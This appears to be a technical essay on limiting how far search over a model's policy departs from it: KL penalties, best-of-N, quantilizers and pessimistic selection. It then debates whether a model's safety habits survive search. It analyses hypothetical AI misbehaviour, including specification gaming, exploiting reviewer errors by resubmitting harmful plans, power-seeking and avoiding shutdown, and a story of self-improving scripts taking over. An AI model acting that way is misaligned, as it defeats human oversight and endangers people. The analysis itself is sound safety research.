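Wachi and colleagues' randomised rule is one of several ways to keep a system close to its policy when the evaluator may be wrong. Most reward high scores but penalise distance from the policy, and one setting controls the size of the penalty. The system imitates the policy when the penalty is large and takes whatever scores best when it is small.

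### The price of leaving the policy

The usual version chooses the probabilities p(a) that make

Σ p(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(p, P)

as large as possible, where P is the prior and λ is the price. The solution is

p(a) = P(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this to three actions.

| Action | Prior | Value | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
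| A | 70% | 0 | 63.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| B | 29% | 0.3 | 35.3% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 0.5 | 1.5% | 18.5% | 99.9% |

With λ at 1, the system behaves almost like the policy. At 0.1 it mostly picks B, which is fairly good and fairly probable under the prior, though not the best action. An action that is r times less probable than its rival under the prior is equally likely to be picked when its value is higher by λ × ln r. If r is 10,000 and λ is 0.1, its value must be 0.92 higher.

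Unlike the penalty in AlphaGo's selection rule, this one doesn't fade as the search grows.

### Chess and Go programs that still play like people

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a search can preserve a policy's style. Their chess policies were the Maia models, each trained to imitate Lichess players in a narrow rating band. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They added an AlphaGo-style search with 50 simulations and varied c, the constant that sets the weight of the prior. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human's move.

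| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points. The search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, it won more than 90% of games against the policy alone and still predicted human moves better than the policy did. With the weakest prior, accuracy fell below that of pure imitation.

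Search helps to predict people because they plan ahead too, and imitation captures this poorly. The Maia model for players rated 1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below them. Search helped more with stronger chess players, who probably plan more deeply, and it helped most when a model predicted players rated higher than those it was trained on.

The value estimates in these experiments also came from networks trained on human games. The results therefore show that the weight of the prior matters, but not that play would stay human-like with an evaluator that favored very different moves. The best c also depends on the number of simulations. Under PUCT's penalty formula, a c of 2 with 35 legal moves gives a λ of about 0.17 at 50 simulations, but only 0.03 at 5,000. The larger search would need a c of about 12 to stay equally close to the policy.

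### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move simultaneously and compete for 34 supply centres. Jacob and colleagues used the version without negotiation, in which players can coordinate only through their moves. Their program searches one turn ahead. It samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitation policy and scores the outcomes with a value network trained on human games. It then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of each player's actions until they approach an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy. The penalty λ lowers each player's score for departing from the human policy.

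With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation. Against six copies of the imitation policy, it scored about 20%, while an equal player would score 14.3%. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and was about 6% more accurate at predicting human moves. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, this version averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for search without the penalty and 7.9% for imitation.

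The search without a penalty also chose from at most 30 actions proposed by the imitation policy, yet it was much worse at predicting human moves. Restricting a search to the policy's proposals therefore isn't enough to preserve the policy's style. The search also has to favour the more probable proposals.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to self-play training. AlphaGo Zero's searches stay close only to the latest policy, so the system can drift a long way over many rounds. Bakhtin and colleagues instead measured distance from the original human policy throughout training. Of the two versions of their program, Diplodocus, the one with larger penalties still predicted human moves well. A program that started from the human policy but had no penalty drifted away from human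 play, as did DORA, which started from scratch.

DORA and two versions of Diplodocus then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is clear, but the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

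Diplodocus provides weaker evidence than the earlier study did that a style survives the search itself. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with a λ of only 0.0001. At that setting, an action 10,000 times less probable than its rival needs an expected score only about 0.1 percentage points higher to make up the difference. The human policy probably influenced the program more through training and through its predictions of the other players, for whom it assumed λ values of up to 0.1. The accuracy figures also come from the trained policy without search.

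### How far best-of-N can move

Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but the number of samples limits how far it can move from the policy. To derive the distance formula that Gao and colleagues used, rank all the answers the policy could write from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose there are no ties. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of N has rank u with density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

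ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

because ln u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as an upper bound. It is about 3.6 nats for 100 samples and 8.2 for 10,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

If the policy can write only a few different answers, the true distance is smaller than the bound. In the earlier example with two answers, 22 samples moved the system by 1.76 nats, below the bound of 2.14. For such cases, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate of the distance that uses the probability of the returned answer.

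This bound doesn't cover tree search. In the earlier ten-step example, checking each step made a one-in-ten-billion solution nearly certain, a shift of 23 nats. Best-of-N would need about 27 billion complete answers before the bound allowed a shift that large.

A KL divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when the probability of one answer changes a lot. Best-of-N can only return an answer it has drawn, so it can make any answer at most N times as probable as it was under the policy. With 10,000 samples, this limit gives almost no protection against an answer whose probability under the policy was 1 in 10,000.

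### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called a quantilizer that caps this increase directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the idea. A quantilizer ranks the policy's options by score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the policy's probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the policy's probabilities. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top-scoring options that together hold 10% of the probability.

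The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, which can be anything that isn't negative.

1. The quantilizer drops some actions and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so its probability for any action a is at most P(a)/q. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability.)
2. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions shows that the expected cost is at most 1/q times the policy's expected cost.

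With q = 0.1, any kind of harm can become at most 10 times as common as under the policy, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or be able to measure it. Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee for every possible kind of harm achieves a higher expected score.

Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, so each extra sample weakens the guarantee. A quantilizer can use extra samples to locate the top 10% more precisely without changing q.

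Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty does not protect against a single bad answer. Suppose the policy writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, and the evaluator scores it 1 point above the others. With λ at 0.1, the exponential formula multiplies its relative weight by e^10, or about 22,000, and the system returns it 69% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns it 0.1% of the time.

In a search with many steps, the factors multiply. Quantilizing each of ten steps with q = 0.1 could make a particular ten-step plan ten billion times as probable. Limiting the increase to a factor of 10 for the whole plan would require a q of about 0.79 at every step, which leaves the evaluator little influence. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of base policy.

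Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. The first rewarded a car for moving right, though the real goal was to get out of a valley, and the second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can collect points forever by trapping the ball. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, and in all three tasks they did better than programs trained to maximise the flawed score.

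Plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers on the car and pinball tasks. A quantilizer clearly outperformed it only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Carey also showed that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action's true worth. Without that limit, imitation has the best guarantee. Only pinball met this condition, yet imitation still did better there, so the practical results didn't follow the theory closely.

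### Pessimistic selection

Another approach is to distrust high scores on unusual answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first analysed why best-of-N gets worse as N grows. Let ε be the evaluator's typical error on the policy's ordinary answers, and let C measure how much more often a better target policy would give its answers than the current policy does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

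C/N + ε√N.

More samples shrink the first term because good answers are more likely to turn up, but they increase the second because the evaluator's rare large errors are also more likely to turn up. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sum is lowest at about 250 samples, at 0.24, and rises to 1 at 10,000. The best guarantee any method can offer is on the order of ε√C, or about 0.04.

Huang and colleagues reach that limit with a rule that gives each answer the probability

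P(a) × max(0, (score − t)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and t is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. In the example with the rare harmful answer, a β of 0.1 returns it 0.11% of the time. The program draws answers and accepts each with a chance that depends on its weight. A larger budget makes it more likely that the program accepts something, but doesn't make the choice greedier.

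In one test, Huang and colleagues used the small model Phi-3-Mini on the GSM8K maths problems with a weak reward model. Best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. The pessimistic rule did better in eight of twelve combinations of benchmark and reward model, but the difference was clear only in the test above. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because they picked the best β for it and didn't tune N for best-of-N.

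In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call that rule too conservative because it can reject unusual but better answers. (Block worked on both papers.) Their method, caution, subtracts a penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers from the policy. When the network predicts this activity badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, and the penalty is large.

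The table shows accuracy with 512 samples from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The penalty network learned only from answers to GSM8K problems.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line, while the penalty favoured a short, correct answer that had it. The method doesn't limit the distance from the policy, and it can't detect a bad answer that looks typical.

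### What closeness costs

All of these methods treat the policy as the safe starting point, so they also preserve its faults. If a policy gives harmful answers 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may give them up to 50% of the time and still meet its guarantee. A policy that imitates people also keeps their blind spots. Staying close to human play helped in Diplomacy because the program had to coordinate with humans, but in Go and chess, self-play programs became stronger by departing from it.

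A strict limit would keep moves like Move 37 rare, since AlphaGo's human-trained policy gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer working from that policy could play Move 37 half the time only if q were at most 0.0002, and any harmful action could then become up to 5,000 times as common as under the policy. A looser limit makes both brilliant and disastrous rare moves more likely, and only the evaluator can distinguish them. When an exact check can do this, as Lean does for finished proofs, a developer has much less reason to keep the search close to its policy.

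## Do a model's trained habits carry over to a search built on it?

Quantilizers and KL penalties are designed to keep a search close to its policy, but most searches over language models have no such limit. A well-behaved model might still make the search well behaved, since it writes all the steps. Or the search might find whatever its evaluator rewards, regardless of how the model behaves on its own. People have argued for both views since at least 2017, mostly in forum posts and philosophy papers, and mostly without experiments.

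### Two ways to improve a policy

According to Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), whether a model's trained habits carry over to a search depends on how the system uses the model. Christiano proposed training other AI systems with AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and training, but replacing the tree search with another process. The system might call the policy many times to split a question into parts and answer each one, or give the policy more time to work on a problem.

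Such a loop settles on a policy that the improvement step can't improve further, so the choice of step matters a lot. Christiano thought that letting a policy "think longer" might make it both smarter and more aligned, meaning closer to wanting what people want, if it was nearly aligned to begin with. He also wrote that using Monte Carlo tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. When a commenter on his post, Gurkenglas, asked how he knew, another commenter, Ofer, answered that the search maximises a given function, and that maximising an imperfect function strongly enough doesn't in general preserve alignment.

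Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, noted that somebody eventually wins a game of Go even if both sides play badly, which keeps the policy grounded in real outcomes. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than his own scheme. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that the comparison with Go can also mislead, because people judge a Go program only by whether it wins. A search that plays better is therefore also doing more of what people want.

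### The case for carry-over

In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Seth Herd (2023) is hopeful about programs that call a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. In AutoGPT, an early example, the user enters the goal and a script asks the model to divide it into subgoals. The model picks an action for each, such as a web search, and the script calls it again to judge whether the action worked, retrying if it didn't. Herd, who has studied for about 20 years how the brain directs its own thinking, expected later versions to predict the outcomes of several options before deciding, much as people do. He compares this to a small Monte Carlo tree search.

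He gives several reasons to expect good behaviour from such a system. The user states the system's goals in English and can include avoiding harm among them. The model learned from human writing, so it should weigh ethical and practical goals roughly as people do, even without much safety training. It also writes its plans down, where people can check them. Getting good behaviour should take little extra work, because developers have to solve most of the same problems to keep an agent working on any goal at all.

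Herd mentions that someone told a similar program, BabyAGI, to make paperclips. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with this goal destroys everything else to make more of them. BabyAGI instead turned to the question of how to align AI. Herd calls the example hand-picked and says that online writing about making paperclips is probably largely about AI alignment. He also expects errors of judgement, wandering trains of thought, and transcripts far too long for people to read.

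The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make a related argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Language agents store their goals in readable language, and people can predict their actions from their apparent beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this helps with three problems: scores that don't capture what the designers want, goals that match the intended ones only during training, and systems that nobody can interpret. Salib and Goldstein (2025) wrote in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that classic arguments about AI risk were about AIs with arbitrary, hard-to-understand goals, and that large language models aren't like that, though they pose risks of their own.

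Applied to search, the argument is:

1. A search returns only what the model proposes.
2. A model trained to behave well rarely proposes harmful plans.
3. So the search rarely returns harmful plans.

### The case for dominance

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a language model that has no wants, no memory and no ability to plan beyond about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

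In the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it, and Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had. Some of the resulting programs write better versions of the script that started them. One begins to record results in a shared database, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down. The model doesn't change, and no single call to it involves a wish to take over. The improvement happens in the structure around the model, which keeps whatever works.

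The story is not strictly about tree search. The original script runs every suggestion and ranks none of them, so selection begins only when the programs start to compete. Veedrac also says that the worry is about optimality itself, because very good answers to general questions put dangerous options within reach, whether or not a search found them. Applied to search, the argument becomes:

1. A large enough search returns whatever scores highest.
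2. The score leaves out safety.
3. So the safety that the model learned in training is lost.

One reader of Veedrac's post objected that it presents a high-level intuition as if it were an argument, and that it is too abstract to be useful. The objection has some merit, because the story leaves out how likely the model is to write any of these programs and how many attempts it would take, and the outcome depends on both.

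### Where the two arguments fail

The first premise of the carry-over argument is true if the model writes every candidate. The second may be true of complete plans, but it is about single samples, and a search draws many samples and doesn't choose among them at random. The conclusion therefore follows only under certain conditions on the budget, the evaluator and the size of the steps.

Suppose a model would write a certain harmful plan once in a million complete answers. The table shows how often different searches would return it. In the last two rows, the plan has six steps and the search draws 44 candidates for each step, but the model's chance of writing the complete plan is still one in a million.

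| Search | Evaluator | Chance of returning the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 complete answers | Ranks the plan first | 0.01% |
| 10 million complete answers | Ranks the plan first | over 99.99% |
| 10 million complete answers | Scores unrelated to harm | 0.0001% |
| Six steps, each with probability 0.1 | Keeps each step of the plan | 94% |
| Five steps with probability 0.5, one with 1 in 31,250 | Keeps each step of the plan | 0.14% |

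With 100 complete answers, the model's habits carry over even under the worst possible evaluator. With 10 million, they carry over only if the evaluator doesn't favour the plan. The step-by-step searches draw just 264 short samples, and there, as in the earlier ten-step example, the result depends on whether the model's reluctance is spread over all the steps or concentrated in one. (The 94% also requires an evaluator that recognises the value of each step early, which real ones often don't.)

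The dominance argument assumes that the search picks the highest-scoring plan and that the evaluator scores only correctness. The first assumption fails when the budget is too small to find that plan, or when the selection rule penalises departures from the policy, as KL-regularised search does. The second holds for software tests and for reward models trained only on correctness, but not for an evaluator that also scores harm, like the one in SAFFRON-1, which made a search safer than its policy.

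Even if both premises are true, the conclusion requires another one. By the odds formula, an evaluator that ignores safety raises the share of unsafe answers only if unsafe answers pass more often than safe ones. Some people would argue that they do, because gaining power or avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so the best-scoring plans tend to be dangerous. J. Dmitri Gallow examined this idea in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, which published Salib and Goldstein's article, he found "grains of truth" in it but thought claims of catastrophe by default were vastly overstated.

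### Tree search instead of feedback training

A forum post called *Proposal* suggests building a system in which the objective dominates. Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce answers that people rate highly. According to the post, it is hard to say what goal the resulting model has. The alternative is to take a purely predictive model, without RLHF, and search for the messages that will earn the highest score from the user at the end of the conversation. Researchers could then treat the system as approximately maximising a known quantity, which might make its alignment easier to study.

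The search works on compressed text. The compression method uses the model's probabilities to give likely messages shorter codes, so a message with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in a million takes about 20. Picking the symbols of a code at random would reproduce the model's usual mix of messages. The search instead picks the symbols that lead to the best predicted score, using the same model to simulate the user's replies and the final rating.

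The model in this design never had any safety training, so it has little good behaviour to carry over. The design relies instead on the evaluator, the model's prediction of what a person will approve of. The author is unsure how the model's properties would affect the agent's goal.

One of the three objections in the comments is that the system would be very dangerous if it worked, since it's lucky that current systems are such poor agents. A second commenter replied that this system only navigates text, but a third didn't find that reassuring, given how much models have learned from text alone. Another reply was that the method needs many samples and so suits small models best.

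The second objection is that RLHF already does nearly the same thing. A model trained this way acts as if it were seeking higher reward within a limit on how far its text can move from what the original model would write. The limit is measured as KL divergence, and making a one-in-a-million message certain uses about 20 bits of it. But RLHF makes this shift during training, so developers can test the finished model before releasing it. With a search, an operator can raise the limit afterwards without changing the model, and the earlier tests may then no longer apply.

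The last objection is to the algorithm. The person raising it would also like an interpretable process between the model and the world, but would prefer an older kind of planning program that calls the language model and reads its answers.

### Good habits in the judge

Supporters of carry-over can reply that the model's habits also affect how it judges plans. Herd's *System 2 alignment* (2025) recommends reviewing a plan before the agent uses a tool or changes its goals or memory. A fresh copy of the model that sees less of the earlier reasoning would do the review, because an agent asked whether it really wants to carry out its own plan usually says yes. The copy would consult written rules and review important decisions more carefully. Supporters can therefore reject the premise that the score leaves out safety.

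Herd cites deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI announced in December 2024, as evidence that models can learn to do this. The method trains a model to reason about a written specification of what to refuse. In one example, a user hides a forbidden request in a cipher, and the model notices while reasoning that its rules forbid an answer. Herd considers the improvement real but not huge, and says the method controls the tendencies of a system that isn't strongly goal-directed. He says he doesn't know whether such techniques will work for much more capable agents.

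If an agent keeps submitting plans after a rejection, its search can exploit the reviewer's errors as it can those of any other evaluator. Suppose the reviewer misses 2% of harmful plans, and each miss is independent of the others. If the agent stops at the first rejection and calls a person, a harmful plan gets through 2% of the time. If it tries again, as AutoGPT does after a failure, and submits up to 50 different harmful plans, one gets through 64% of the time.

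Leventov (2023), in *An LLM-based “exemplary actor”*, describes a more thorough review loop. The model drafts a plan, then criticises and revises it with a textbook on ethics, physics or another subject in its input. It does this with each textbook in turn, and repeats the whole series until the plan no longer changes substantially. Leventov concedes that patterns of thought alien to humans could still shape the plan without appearing in the model's explanation. Anyone with direct access to the model could also skip the loop.

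Alex Turner rejects the other premise, that a capable system returns whatever scores highest. In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he says he usually considers at most three plans and relies mostly on learned habits of thought. He argues that an agent that knew its judgement was fallible would avoid looking for plans that fool it. Another commenter replied that people search only a little and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies, and that an AI as capable as human society might have to search as much as society does. Turner thought that in most of these cases other people had tried to persuade the victims, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

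The best reply for dominance is that a search can still find another harmful route after a safeguard blocks the first. In Veedrac's story, the user forbids the model to call itself, and it suggests using another model. The user then asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, which leads to a dangerous technology. Each answer is readable, but the reader would have to understand where it leads. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay adds that Christiano worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed resource-intensive defences, while discussions of language agents seem to leave this out.

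### What would count against each view

The carry-over view would be hard to defend if searches, at budgets people actually use, often completed plans that their model refuses to write. It would also be weaker if models acting as reviewers regularly approved steps they refuse to write, or if people reading the transcripts missed the harmful plans. The dominance view would be hard to defend if harmful results stayed rare in very large searches even though the evaluator clearly scored them higher.

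One way to test both would be to run the same search with two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, on tasks where the best-scoring plan breaks a rule. Suppose the trained version writes such a plan once in 1,000 samples and the untrained version once in 10. Best-of-N would then return a rule-breaking plan this often:

| Samples | With safety training | Without |
|---|---|---|
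| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Safety training would appear to make an enormous difference in an experiment with 100 samples and no difference in one with 10,000, so researchers would have to try several sample budgets. If the difference stayed large at all of them, the trained habits would be limiting the search in a way that the dominance argument can't explain.
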